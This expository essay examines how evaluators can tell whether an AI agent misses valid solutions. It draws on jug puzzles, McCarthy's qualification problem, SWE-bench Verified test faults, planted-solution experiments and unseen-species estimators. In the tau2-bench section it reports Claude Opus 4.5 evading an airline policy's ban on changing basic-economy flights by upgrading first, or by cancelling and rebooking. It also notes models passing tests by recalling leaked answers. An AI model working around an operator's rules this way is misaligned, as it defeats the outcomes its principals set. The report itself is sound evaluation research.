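| None | 14 | 1 in 192 |
| Fill the small jug first | 4 | 1 in 96 |
| Draw at most 9 litres from the tap | 1 | 1 in 48 |
| Never use "fill large" | 1 | 1 in 3 |

The last two instructions both leave the small-first plan as the only answer, but one helps much more than the other. If the agent can't fill the large jug, the rule against going back determines almost every step. The only real choice comes at (5, 1), where the agent can fill the small jug, empty the small jug or empty the large one. The limit on water leaves most of the choices open, so an agent that finds the plan under that limit has worked out more of it itself. An evaluator who can choose between cues should therefore prefer the one that helps a blind agent least.

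Zhou and Li calculated a similar baseline. Once the first number and operator are fixed, an average of 7.0% of the possible continuations reach the target, so the PPO model's 21.2% is about three times the success rate of continuing at random. On four-number problems, which leave more work after the opening, the model's success rate fell to 4.9%, but the baseline was also lower, at 1.3%. The model therefore contributed something beyond the cue in both cases, though its advantage over the baseline is smaller than the nearly twelvefold rise from 1.8% to 21.2% suggests.

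They also checked the openings and found that they revealed nothing about the rest of the solution. Openings cut from the model's own successful reasoning failed this check. When such an extract ended just after the first operator of the final answer, the model succeeded 99.9% of the time, because the earlier reasoning had already worked out the answer. Testing with those extracts would therefore have measured little more than copying.

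A failed cue also doesn't show that a solution was out of reach, because a stronger cue might work. When the PPO model retried after an unsuccessful attempt, giving it only the first number produced a 1.5% success rate in the chosen family, no better than a general invitation to retry. Giving it the first calculation raised the rate to 21.1%.

When the baseline is known, success after a cue supports the claim that the agent can reach this solution with this help. It doesn't show that the agent would find the solution unaided, let alone that it considered and rejected it. An agent that follows one fixed search order and stops at the first answer would pass many of these tests without comparing two solutions.

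Evidence about what the agent considered has to come from its work on the original task. In a small exploratory test with 24 puzzles per model, Hou and Tang cut a model's written reasoning at 10% intervals and let the model continue 16 times from each cut. On puzzles with six solutions, the cut typically had to come 70% to 80% of the way through before nine in ten continuations ended in the original answer. Other endings were therefore still possible well into the reasoning, but this shows only that the model had not yet settled on its answer. It could have been undecided without comparing the alternatives.

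## Why the guarantee does not carry over to open-ended tasks

An evaluator needs to know the valid solutions before testing an agent with clues and forbidden actions. That knowledge depends on the choice of task model, cost bound, sameness relation and validator. Once these are fixed, a complete reference guarantees that if a sequence of the model's actions is within the cost bound and the validator accepts it, the sequence is either on the list or made redundant by a listed plan under the sameness relation.

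For the jug task with a bound of 8, a certificate can prove that the two-plan subset list is complete. The proof doesn't cover a plan of nine steps or one that uses a seventh action.

An *open-ended task*, such as repairing a program or helping an airline passenger, has no formal model that fixes the possible actions, the valid solutions or the standard of success in advance. At least one of the four choices is therefore missing or disputed, and how the guarantee fails depends on which one.

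### A five-step plan for real jugs

No jug plan in the model takes fewer than six steps. But if the jugs are real cylinders, a person can measure 4 litres in five:

| Step | Action | Large jug | Small jug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fill large | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | Tilt large until half remains | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Fill small | 2.5 | 3 |
| 4 | Tilt small until half remains | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | Pour small into large | 4 | 0 |

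Tilting the cylinder until the water's surface runs from the rim to the opposite edge of the base leaves exactly half the water, because the surface then divides the cylinder into two parts of the same shape. GeeksforGeeks' *Cylindrical Glass and Water Measurement* uses the same position to test whether a glass is half full.

The proof about six steps is still correct, because it covers only six actions and tilting is not one of them. But the conclusion that nobody can measure 4 litres with these jugs in five steps is false. The proof's checker can't detect the problem because it examines only moves in the model. If someone added "tilt large" to the model, the proof would fail, because the new action leads from (5, 0) to (2.5, 0), which is not in the proof's table.

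With both tilting actions in the model, the list for a bound of 5 has six plans, one for each way to order the fills and tilts so that the agent fills each jug before tilting it. In the original model, the list for that bound is empty, so an evaluator using it would wrongly mark "it can't be done in five steps" as correct and the tilting plan as invalid.

Some puzzle setters try to exclude tilting. NIE's *Jugs* (2017), a worksheet from Singapore's National Institute of Education, states that the jugs have no markings and that their cross-section is not uniform. These conditions rule out cylinders, but not a barrel whose top half mirrors its bottom half, which a person can still tilt to leave it half full. They also don't stop anyone from scratching a mark on a jug or weighing the water.

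### The qualification problem

The computer scientist John McCarthy called a closely related difficulty the *qualification problem*. Saying exactly when an action will succeed would require listing an impractical number of conditions, and someone could always think of another. For example, a rowing boat gets people across a river only if it has unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other.

McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, discusses the river puzzle with three missionaries, three cannibals and a boat for two. The usual model records only how many missionaries, cannibals and boats are on the starting bank. In that model, there are four shortest plans, each with 11 crossings. McCarthy imagines a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge. The puzzle neither mentions a bridge nor rules one out. When the setter excludes bridges, the solver suggests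 a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When the setter gives up and explains the solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak.

A bridge would make the list of plans incomplete, and a leaking boat would make it unsound, because the plans on it wouldn't work. Katz, Lee and colleagues kept several orderings of the same actions on their lists to guard against unsoundness. This protects against a missing condition on a known action, but not against a missing action. Liew's search of the ARC-AGI-3 games was incomplete in two games because its actions didn't include the winning click.

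McCarthy's proposed solution is *circumscription*, a formal rule for conjecturing that the only relevant objects are those that the known facts require. Applied to the puzzle, it leads to the conclusion that there is no bridge and nothing wrong with the boat. McCarthy explains in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, another part of the same paper, that new facts can invalidate such a conclusion, whereas in standard logic whatever follows from a set of facts still follows after more are added. For example, the news that there is a bridge a mile upstream doesn't contradict anything in the puzzle, but it overturns the conclusion that the travellers need the boat.

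The claim that a list of plans is complete can be a proved result or a conjecture. Within the jug model, "these are the only six actions" is a premise, and the rest is an ordinary proof. For real jugs, the same sentence is a conjecture, and anyone can refute it by tilting a jug. McCarthy likewise says that circumscription seems to be a rule of inference in puzzles but "a rule of conjecture" in life. *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (1972), a note filed under his initials, says that a person whom the travellers asked for advice at the river would want to know whether there was a bridge, while a person reading the puzzle would regard that question as against its spirit.

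An evaluator who accepts that the list could be incomplete might try to estimate how likely that is, but McCarthy doubts that probabilities help here. People settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they have thought of bridges or sea monsters, so they have no set of possibilities to assign probabilities to. Similarly, an evaluator who has never thought of tilting can't estimate how likely someone is to do it.

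### MacGyver problems

Sometimes the agent's own model lacks an action. *The MacGyver Test* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2017) defines a class of such tasks using two planning models. The *world* contains every state, action and transition available to agents of a given type, and the *subdomain* contains the part that one agent currently knows about. In a *MacGyver problem*, the goal is reachable in the world but not in the agent's subdomain.

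In one of Sarathy and Scheutz's examples, an agent has to tighten a screw, but the screwdriver is missing. The agent's model allows it to turn a screw only with a tool designed for screws, so it has no plan until it discovers that a coin also works. In another, the agent must move a block without touching it, and has to learn that it can cover the block with a towel and push them both. They call such a discovery a *domain extension*, and allow it to come from observation, advice or introspection. Once the agent has made the discovery, the task is an ordinary planning problem.

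Measuring 4 litres in five steps is a MacGyver problem for an agent that knows only the six original actions. (The formula in the paper, read literally, requires every newly reachable state to satisfy the goal. Tilting also makes (2.5, 0) reachable, which doesn't satisfy it. The paper's own examples need only one new goal state, so that must be the intended meaning.)

An evaluator who had the world model could list every plan in it and see which ones lie beyond the agent's subdomain. Sarathy and Scheutz prove that a program can decide whether a task is a MacGyver problem, although they also show that this is intractable in general. Their proof works because they define the world as a finite planning model, which a program can search. The definition therefore shifts the difficulty from the agent to the evaluator, who needs a world model that already includes the coin's use as a screwdriver.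 Nobody has such a model for the physical world.

Later papers on creative problem solving point out other gaps in the definition. *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2022) objects that it doesn't describe how an agent might change its knowledge. *Creative Problem Solving in Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) says the definition suits planning better than learning. The second point matters for language models because they have no written set of actions, so an evaluator can't look up whether "tilt the jug" was in a model's subdomain before the model answered.

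An agent may also know an action that the evaluator's model lacks. Whether it then gets credit depends on the validator.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

A validator for jug plans can't be wrong about the model, because the model defines which plans are valid. Programming tasks seldom have such a definition. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, contains 500 problems from real software projects. A language model reads a description of a fault or missing feature and changes the code. The grader then runs tests that the language model hasn't seen, which come from the project developers' own change.

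OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
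| Wide tests, which check for things the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one of the narrow cases, the task is to add support for type hints to a program that draws diagrams of Python code. The developers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import. The description never mentions it, so a model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error. In one of the wide cases, the developers fixed three faults in a function of SymPy, a mathematics library. The description covers only one of them but the tests check all three, so models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.

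These tests accept only the solution the developers chose, so an evaluator who relied on them would report that a model had found no solution when it had found a different valid one. Three experts had reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release to remove faults of this kind, but some remained.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems from those its model tended to fail, so they are not a random sample. The 82 faulty problems make up 59.4% of that sample, but The Decoder, a technology news site, wrongly applied this figure to the whole benchmark. They are 16.4% of all 500 problems, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 are faulty too. The Decoder also points to a possible strategic motive for retiring the benchmark, since leaked answers can make competitors' models look better.

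Leaked answers make the narrow tests even harder to interpret. For one problem in Django, a web framework, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. A model can therefore pass such a test by remembering the developers' solution, while another fails with a valid solution of its own.

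### A permitted route scored as a failure

With better tests, the engineers could have agreed on most of these cases. In other tasks, people disagree about what counts as valid even when they know exactly what the agent did. τ²-bench, from the company Sierra, simulates customer service. In its airline section, a written policy forbids the agent from changing the flights on a basic economy ticket. When a customer asks for such a change, the grader counts refusal as the correct response.

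Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a way around the rule. The policy lets every passenger change cabin and lets passengers in other cabins change their flights, so the model upgraded the customer's ticket and then changed the flights. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

The relevant part of the policy fits into a small planning task:

- The state consists of the cabin and the flights.
- "Upgrade" and "downgrade" change the cabin and are always allowed.
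- "Change flights" is allowed only outside basic economy.
- The customer starts in basic economy on the old flights, and the goal is the new flights.

The shortest plan has two steps, "upgrade" and "change flights". A planner would have found it immediately, so the designers could have learned that their rules allowed a plan their grader rejected before any agent found it. But they couldn't have used the planner to decide whether to correct the rules or the grader.

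Anthropic has described the upgrade route in conflicting ways. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls it legitimate, and a guide on Anthropic's engineering site describes it as a better solution for the user. But the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model, says that the route led to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". Both judgements are reasonable, because the route is acceptable if the policy is read as a list of permitted steps but not if it is read as a ban on an outcome. The system card also describes a second loophole, in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one, on the grounds that this was not a modification.

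When the researchers rewrote the policy to say that it was meant to prevent every path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. The designers can therefore settle the matter by stating their intention, but they have to notice the ambiguity first. Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline section, which changed how its models compared:

| Model | Original | Corrected |
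|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

In the original version, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are level, and Opus 4.1 is 7 points behind them. In the corrected version, Opus 4.5 leads by about 10 points and the other two are level. The corrections covered several faults in the tasks and the grading, so the table doesn't show how much of the change came from closing the loopholes. Anthropic was also correcting a test of its own models, although it submitted the corrections to the benchmark's authors.

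A wrong reference affects the grading of other agents too. An agent that refused the customer at once got full marks, but if the upgrade route was permitted, it had missed a way to help. Answer keys can also require invalid actions. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a Princeton version of the benchmark's predecessor, keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. It excludes, among others, tasks whose answer keys require the agent to cancel flights that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel.

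### No agreed bound or sameness relation

Even with a perfect validator, an evaluator would still lack a cost bound. The obvious cost in the jug task is the number of steps. The cost of a change to a program could depend on its length, its speed or how hard it is to maintain, and these measures can conflict. A programmer can also lengthen any correct change by adding a comment, so without a bound there are infinitely many correct changes. A bound on length makes the number finite but doesn't help much, because there are more than 10³⁹⁵ ways to fill 200 characters with the 95 printable ASCII characters.

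It is just as unclear when two changes count as the same strategy. In the type-hint problem, one programmer might write a helper function called `get_annotation`, while another puts the same steps directly where the program needs them. Most people would call this one strategy, yet the tests accept the first version and reject the second. Counting two changes as the same when the resulting programs behave identically on every input has two problems. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, and if the description fully specifies the correct behaviour, every correct change would count as the same strategy.

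In the airline task, these choices determine whether the evaluator sees the plan that an airline looking for holes in its policy would want to see first. With a bound of 2, the list contains only the upgrade route. A bound of 3 adds a version in which the agent downgrades the ticket again at the end, an option the system card mentions. The customer then holds a basic economy ticket with changed flights, which the policy forbids. But the subset list omits this plan because its actions are those of the two-step plan plus one more.

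A task can also meet all four conditions and still have too many plans to list, as many of the planning competition tasks do.

### Restoring the guarantee for part of a task

Complete lists can still be useful outside puzzles, because an evaluator can often formalise part of an open-ended task, and the guarantee then holds for that part.

The SymPy problem is a good example because the faulty function itself missed a solution. The function is supposed to find every x from 0 to p − 1 for which xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. For n = 5, a = 289 and p = 17, there are only 17 values to try, and the only solution is 0, which the function didn't return. An evaluator could list every solution for thousands of small inputs and compare a repaired function's answers with those lists. This check would accept any correct repair without needing a list of possible repairs.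 It would not show whether the function works on larger inputs or whether the code is readable.

Restricting the agent's tools can also restore the guarantee. An agent that controls the jugs through a simulator with six commands can't tilt them. Similarly, the airline agent can alter a booking only through a fixed set of software functions. A program could in principle try every sequence of calls up to a given length and record the resulting bookings. In both cases, the software rules out any other action, provided it works as intended. The ARC-AGI-3 software didn't always work as intended, since it could record an internal error as a win.

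It would be unfair to blame an agent for missing a plan it had no means of carrying out, so a list that covers only the agent's actual tools may be all an evaluator needs. This argument is strong for agents that act only through a few simple functions, but weaker when a tool accepts free text or runs any program the agent writes, because the tool then allows unlimited different actions. Even the airline agent talks to its customers, and a well-chosen explanation might persuade one to accept a different flight.

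Restricting the task also hides some of what an evaluator may want to learn. Sarathy and Scheutz designed their test to measure resourcefulness, and a simulator with six commands can't show whether an agent would have thought of tilting. An agent that finds every plan on the simulator's list might still overlook the five-step plan when it has real jugs.

Complete lists for the parts of a task also don't add up to a complete list for the whole. Suppose a cook needs 4 litres of water for a soup. An evaluator can list every way to measure it with the jugs, but the cook could weigh out 4 kilograms of water instead, or make 5 litres of soup. Those plans skip the measuring task, so they don't appear on any list of ways to do it. The evaluator can still report that the agent missed a particular jug plan, but can say that it missed nothing only among the ways to measure 4 litres with these two jugs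 and six actions.

### Whether misses on puzzles predict misses elsewhere

A complete list of valid plans for a puzzle can't prove what an agent missed on an open-ended task, but the agent's behaviour on puzzles might still predict its behaviour elsewhere. Similarly, a school test can predict job performance even though the job contains none of the test's questions. The evidence on whether puzzles predict misses in this way is so far indirect.

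The closest evidence comes from Zhou and Li, who tested whether the narrowing they had seen in Countdown also occurs in ordinary mathematics problems. They used six collections, from school arithmetic to competition problems, and collected 64 answers to each problem from models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Nobody can list every valid solution to these problems, so Zhou and Li couldn't calculate coverage and instead measured how much the first calculation varied between answers. It varied less after reinforcement learning, as in Countdown. The explanation from Countdown applied only partly, because the trained models there could still complete the solutions they no longer started, while on longer mathematics problems completing a solution also became difficult.

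This result shows how concentrated the model's solutions are, but not whether it missed valid ones. If a problem gives a distance and a time and asks for a speed, nearly every solution will begin with the same division, and a model that always begins that way hasn't overlooked anything. Without a list of valid solutions, we can't tell whether low variety means that the model ignores alternatives or that few exist. The mathematics problems also have final answers that a program can check, so they are more like puzzles than customer service.

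Wang and colleagues limit their conclusions to small puzzles whose solutions a program can list, and they leave open whether the results extend to settings such as medical diagnosis or scientific research. There is some reason for caution, because the results don't always carry over from one kind of puzzle to another. For example, of the three models, Claude gave the most varied answers in Minesweeper and the least varied in mazes, although the differences in mazes are within the margin of error.

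Difficulty was even less predictable. Wang and colleagues compared how long people took to solve each puzzle with how much text the models generated while reasoning about it. Within a single kind of puzzle, the models tended to generate more text on the puzzles that took people longer, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlation was negative, between −0.51 and −0.32, largely because arithmetic puzzles took people the longest and every model generated the least text on them. A relationship that holds within one kind of task can therefore reverse when an evaluator combines several kinds, even if all of them are small puzzles.

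Neither study directly tests whether models with low coverage on puzzles also overlook more in open-ended work. To do so, researchers would calculate each model's coverage on puzzles, then record how often the same model overlooks valid options in open-ended work that experts have examined closely.

Some connection may still exist, because Hou and Tang's models behaved as if they reported the first solution they reached, and a model with that tendency would probably repeat itself in open-ended tasks too. But the tendency makes individual misses hard to predict, because the first solution depends on how the problem is presented.

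Low coverage also does not show that a model lacks ideas, because a model that takes the same clever route every time could still find a plan that is missing from the evaluator's list. In the airline task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a route that the grader's designers had not anticipated, and the system card reports that the behaviour persisted across several versions of the model during development.

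## What can be claimed without a complete list

An evaluator who can't list every valid solution to a task can still show that an agent missed one by finding a valid solution that the agent didn't. That example provides no information about solutions nobody has thought of. Researchers obtain such examples by planting a solution where the agent will come across it, pooling the answers of many agents, or searching a simulator. They also use statistics to estimate how many solutions they haven't seen.

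### Planted solutions

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put a complete solution to each task into the agent's working environment. They used three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (jobs at a computer's command line), SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and AppWorld (everyday chores in simulated apps, like managing emails). In the first two, the solution was a script called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was an extra command that the help text described as returning the complete solution to the task.

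In the table, "seen" is the percentage of runs in which the solution appeared in the output of a command the agent ran, and "used" is the percentage in which the agent ran a command that referred to the solution. The last row is a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning trained on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

| Agent | Terminal-Bench, seen / used | SWE-bench, seen / used | AppWorld, seen / used |
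|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81 / 37 | 98 / 17 | 98 / 0.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 79 / 50 | 53 / 6 | 100 / 0.3 |
| Command A, trained | 80 / 50 | 94 / 15 | 91 / 6 |

In the first two benchmarks, an agent could "see" the solution just by listing the files in its folder. The AppWorld result is more striking because the help text stated what the command did.

Ignoring a solution does no harm if the agent succeeds anyway, as GLM-4.7 did in 62% of its AppWorld runs. The runs that matter are those where the agent saw the solution and failed. On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the command in 97.5% of runs and failed in 56.9%, so it did both in at least 54%.

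An agent might also choose not to use the solution. To check this, Engländer and colleagues had a language model classify the agent's reasoning in runs where gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 saw the solution but didn't use it, covering the three turns after each sighting. It found no case of an agent suspecting a trap. The agent said it preferred its own approach in 0.2% to 4.9% of these runs, depending on the model and benchmark. In most of the others, the agent never mentioned the solution in its reasoning. The main exception was gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, which mentioned the solution in about half of these runs but usually made no plan to look at it.

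This is good evidence that the agents rarely gave a reason for rejecting the solution, but weaker evidence that they had none. The classifier was GLM-4.7, one of the two models being examined, although the researchers checked 50 of its classifications by hand and found the quoted evidence correct. A model trained not to copy answer keys might also ignore a file called `solution.sh` without comment. The name doesn't seem to be the main cause, since gpt-oss-120b's rate of use on Terminal-Bench stayed at about 37% when the file was renamed `README.md`. A lack of encouragement doesn't explain that rate either, because the standard Terminal-Bench prompt already included an instruction to investigate every file the agents found.

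When the researchers told gpt-oss-120b to run the file, it used the file in 95% of runs but succeeded in only 82%. It therefore failed in at least 13% of runs despite using the solution, although following the solution should have guaranteed success. An evaluator should check that a planted solution works in the agent's set-up before treating it as a witness.

Planting a solution tests whether an agent notices it, which is different from thinking of it. Suppose a note beside the jugs describes the small-first plan. An agent that reads the note and then says 4 litres can't be measured has missed a plan it had just read. An agent that copies the note hasn't shown that it could have found the plan itself. Neither result shows how many other plans the agent would miss.

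### Pooled answers

An evaluator can plant only a solution that is already known. To find others, the evaluator can collect valid answers from many agents and people and group the equivalent ones. The evaluator can then score each agent by the share of this pool that it produced.

Researchers who compare search engines have long used pools of judged documents. The collections at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) are too large for anyone to read in full, so assessors judge only the top-ranked documents from the participating systems, and the scoring treats all others as irrelevant. Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, tested whether this was fair by rescoring each system without the relevant documents that it alone had contributed. The comparisons between systems remained largely reliable, but he concluded that many relevant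 documents were probably missing from the pool. The scores therefore overstated how much of the relevant material each system had found.

A pool can also penalise unusual answers. Suppose ten agents give the large-first jug plan, and an eleventh, whose answers are not in the pool, gives the small-first plan. If the evaluator uses the pool as an answer key, the first ten score 100% and the eleventh scores zero. With a validator, the evaluator can confirm that the new plan works and add it to the pool. All eleven agents then score 50%, although the first ten have not changed their answers.

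Adding more language models may not fill the gaps, because different models often share a default. Hou and Tang found that some changes to a puzzle's labels moved two models to the same new default. This happened on 64% to 75% of the puzzles, depending on the pair, compared with 22% to 27% by chance.

Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, measure coverage on practical tasks. For each attempt yᵢ, a program τ checks the output and returns the set of useful outcomes it contains. A second function u turns the combined set into a score:

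VTC(y₁, …, yₖ) = u(τ(y₁) ∪ … ∪ τ(yₖ))

An outcome that appears twice counts only once. The benchmark has five tasks, each with its own sameness relation.

| Task | Outcomes counted as different | Score | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a molecule with given properties | Structural cores | Number found | 20 |
| Repair a security fault in a program | Sets of functions changed | Number found | 10 |
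| Write tests that expose faulty programs | Classes of fault | Share of a fixed list | 5 |
| Suggest diagnoses for a medical case | Diagnoses | Share of a fixed list | 5 |
| Find evidence for a complex question | Aspects of the question supported | Weighted share of a fixed list | 10 |

The first two scores count what a model found without estimating how much it missed. The other three measure the share of a fixed list that the model found, but that list may be incomplete. For example, the list of faults is a pool of 6,422 classes drawn from incorrect programs submitted to programming contests, so it lacks any fault that no contestant's program had. The list of diagnoses comes from human experts, and a model gets no credit for a reasonable diagnosis that they left out. A model that covers 60% of their list has therefore not necessarily missed 40% of the reasonable diagnoses.

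The lists are still useful for comparing models. Le Bronnec and Yokota tested four models at three temperatures, with and without extended reasoning. In four of the five tasks, the configuration with the highest coverage after one attempt did not have the highest coverage after all attempts. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 increased coverage in 38 of 40 comparisons, although the quality of single answers fell in 25 of those 38. Showing a model its earlier answers and asking for a different one raised average coverage by 8% in the evidence task but lowered it by 12% in the repair task.

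These comparisons also depend on which outcomes the relation treats as the same. In the repair task, two patches that change the same function count as one outcome, even if they fix it in different ways.

### Plans from a simulator

A pool contains only answers that someone has already given, but a program can use a simulator to search for new ones. The simulator takes a state and an action and returns the next state, but doesn't give the action's preconditions and effects. Plan forbidding has to rewrite the actions, so it can't work with a simulator directly.

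Benke, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse, Top-k, and Top-Quality Planning Over Simulators*, use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of action sequences by repeating four steps:

1. Follow the tree from the start, favouring branches that have done well or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Add a new action at the end.
3. Play on from there, for example with random actions, and record the reward.
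4. Update the estimated value of every branch on the path.

A second program then takes plans from the finished tree in order of quality. At each step of a plan, it divides the value of the chosen branch by the value of the best available branch, then multiplies these ratios together to get the plan's score. The best plan scores 1. If "fill small" has half the value of "fill large" at the start of the jug task, every plan that begins with the small jug scores at most 0.5, and a user who asks for plans that score at least 0.8 won't see any of them.

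Benke and colleagues prove that their program finds every plan in the tree that meets the user's conditions. The proof covers the whole task only if the search has unlimited time and memory, because a finite tree may lack some branches. They also warn that the search concentrates on promising branches and can leave barely explored those far from the best plan, where an evaluator would expect to find a different strategy.

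An incomplete set of plans can still be useful. In one experiment, a planner chose routes for up to five drones across a battlefield without knowing where the enemies were. At medium to high risk, a varied set of routes got at least one drone through 1.8 to 3.7 times as often as the single best route.

*Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (Abdelwahed, Toniolo and colleagues, 2025) adapts the FBI planner to simulators. The new version tries shorter sequences first and discards any state that doesn't contain a new combination of i facts. It starts with i = 1 and raises i if it finds no plan.

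If each fact in the jug task is the amount in one jug, the search with i = 1 reaches (2, 3) but discards (2, 0), because it has already seen 2 litres in the large jug and, separately, an empty small jug. It ends without finding a plan. With i = 2, it finds the large-first plan. Under the paper's pseudocode for finding further plans, the next search finds the small-first plan and the one after finds nothing. Each search keeps only one route to each state, so the other twelve plans of at most eight steps never appear. An empty result from this planner therefore doesn't prove that no plan is left. In the paper's tests, a simpler version found a plan for only 434 of 1,358 tasks, which doesn't show that the other 924 have no solution.

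A complete list is sometimes possible even when using a simulator. With six jug commands and at most eight steps, there are only 2,015,538 possible sequences, so a program could try them all. The list is no longer guaranteed to be complete when there are too many sequences and the search has to skip some.

### Estimating what remains unseen

Biologists face a similar problem when they have caught some of the species in an area and want to know how many species they have missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces work on this problem from Fisher's study of animal populations to Efron and Thisted's study of the words Shakespeare knew but never used in his surviving writings. In each case, the evidence about unseen types comes from the types that appear only once or twice.

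Suppose an agent gives 32 correct answers, using eight different strategies in total. Four strategies appear once, two appear twice, and the other two account for the remaining 24 answers. Let n be the number of answers, S the number of strategies seen, and f₁ and f₂ the numbers of strategies seen exactly once and exactly twice.

The *Good–Turing* estimate of the chance that the next answer will show a new strategy is f₁/n, here 4/32 or 12.5%. If we set aside one of the 32 answers at random, the chance that its strategy is absent from the other 31 is 4/32, because four strategies appear only once. The answer we set aside is like a new answer that follows the other 31, so this fraction serves as the estimate. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and largely credited it to Alan Turing, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025).

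This gives the probability of seeing a new strategy, but not how many remain unseen. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) treats the two as separate quantities. The 12.5% could belong to one unseen strategy or be spread over a hundred rare ones.

*Chao1* estimates the number:

S + f₁² / (2f₂) = 8 + 4² / (2 × 2) = 12

The formula comes from comparing expected counts. If an agent gives strategy i an average of λᵢ times in a sample of this size, the expected numbers of strategies seen zero times, once and twice are approximately

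Σe^(−λᵢ), Σλᵢe^(−λᵢ) and ½Σλᵢ²e^(−λᵢ)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected number of unseen strategies is at least the square of the expected f₁ divided by twice the expected f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of strategies seen exactly once and exactly twice. The two sides are equal only if all strategies are equally common. Chao1 uses this lower bound as its estimate of the unseen strategies, so it tends to underestimate the total.

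A version that corrects for bias in small samples, S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)), gives 10 instead of 12. Another estimate, S / (1 − f₁/n), gives about 9. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) discusses this estimate for counting the different meanings in a model's answers. The estimated number of unseen strategies ranges from one to four, even with the same answers and the same relation.

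Suppose the agent gives the large-first jug plan 32 times. No strategy appears exactly once or twice, so the original Chao1 formula divides zero by zero. The corrected version estimates a total of one strategy, and Good–Turing estimates a zero chance of a new one, even though the small-first plan also exists. The agent might occasionally produce that plan, because by the exact version of the 3/n rule, 32 identical answers are compatible with a rate of up to 8.9% for all other plans combined. The evaluator should report that limit instead of the estimate of zero.

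These methods estimate what the agent would still produce if it kept answering under the same conditions, not what is possible. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) collect short pieces of instruction that improve a model's performance. They take these from web searches, another model's suggestions and the records of an automatic prompt optimiser, and use the corrected Chao1 formula to estimate how many they haven't found. (Their main text prints the original formula without S, but a footnote gives the corrected one in full.) They say their estimates cover only what these sources have not yet supplied.

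*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) makes a stronger claim. It uses a smoothed version of Good–Turing to predict how many new items, such as theorems, a model would name if the questioning continued. Its experiments extrapolate from about 100,000 queries to 100 times as many additional queries, and it treats the predicted total as an estimate of all the knowledge encoded in the model. But a model may be able to do things it hardly ever does unprompted, like the families of solutions Zhou and Li's PPO model completed only when given the opening. An estimate based only on unprompted answers could miss most of those families.

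### Testing the substitutes where the answer is known

On a task with a complete list, an evaluator could measure how far each of these methods falls short by hiding the list, applying the method and comparing the result with the list. No one appears to have published such a test for the methods described here. The closest is a check by Spangher and colleagues, who predicted the value of up to eight further pieces of instruction and found little error. Their check only tested a prediction about the same sources, rather than about everything that exists.

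The published ModeBench results allow a rough test of Good–Turing, even though the catalogues may be incomplete. d'Aliberti and colleagues calculate how many solutions a smaller sample would contain by averaging over all possible subsets of the answers. A solution that appears c times in N answers is in a random subset of k answers with probability

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With N = 512 and k = 256, a solution that appears once has a one-half chance of being left out. Each such solution therefore adds half a solution to the average gain from the last 256 answers. In graph colouring, that gain was at most 0.27, so at most 0.54 solutions per problem appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is then at most 0.54/512, or about 0.1%. At the easiest level, however, the model had found only about 2.5 of the roughly six known colourings.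 The estimate may be right about the model's next answer, but an evaluator who took it as a sign that the list was nearly complete would be badly wrong.

The jug task shows how the sameness relation affects the estimates. Suppose an agent gives 32 answers, 28 of which are the large-first plan. The other four each appear once:

- the large-first plan with "empty small" at the end
- the large-first plan after filling and emptying the small jug
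- the large-first plan after filling and emptying the large jug
- the version that starts by filling the small jug, pouring it into the large one and topping up the large one

The next table compares the corrected Chao1 estimate with the true number of strategies for a bound of 8.

| List | Strategies seen | Seen once | Chance the next is new | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
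| Top-quality | 5 | 4 | 12.5% | 11 | 14 |
| Unordered | 5 | 4 | 12.5% | 11 | 7 |
| Subset | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 2 |

The estimate is too low for the top-quality list and too high for the unordered list. For the subset list, it misses the only other strategy. Chao1 underestimates only on average, so the estimate from a single sample can be too high.

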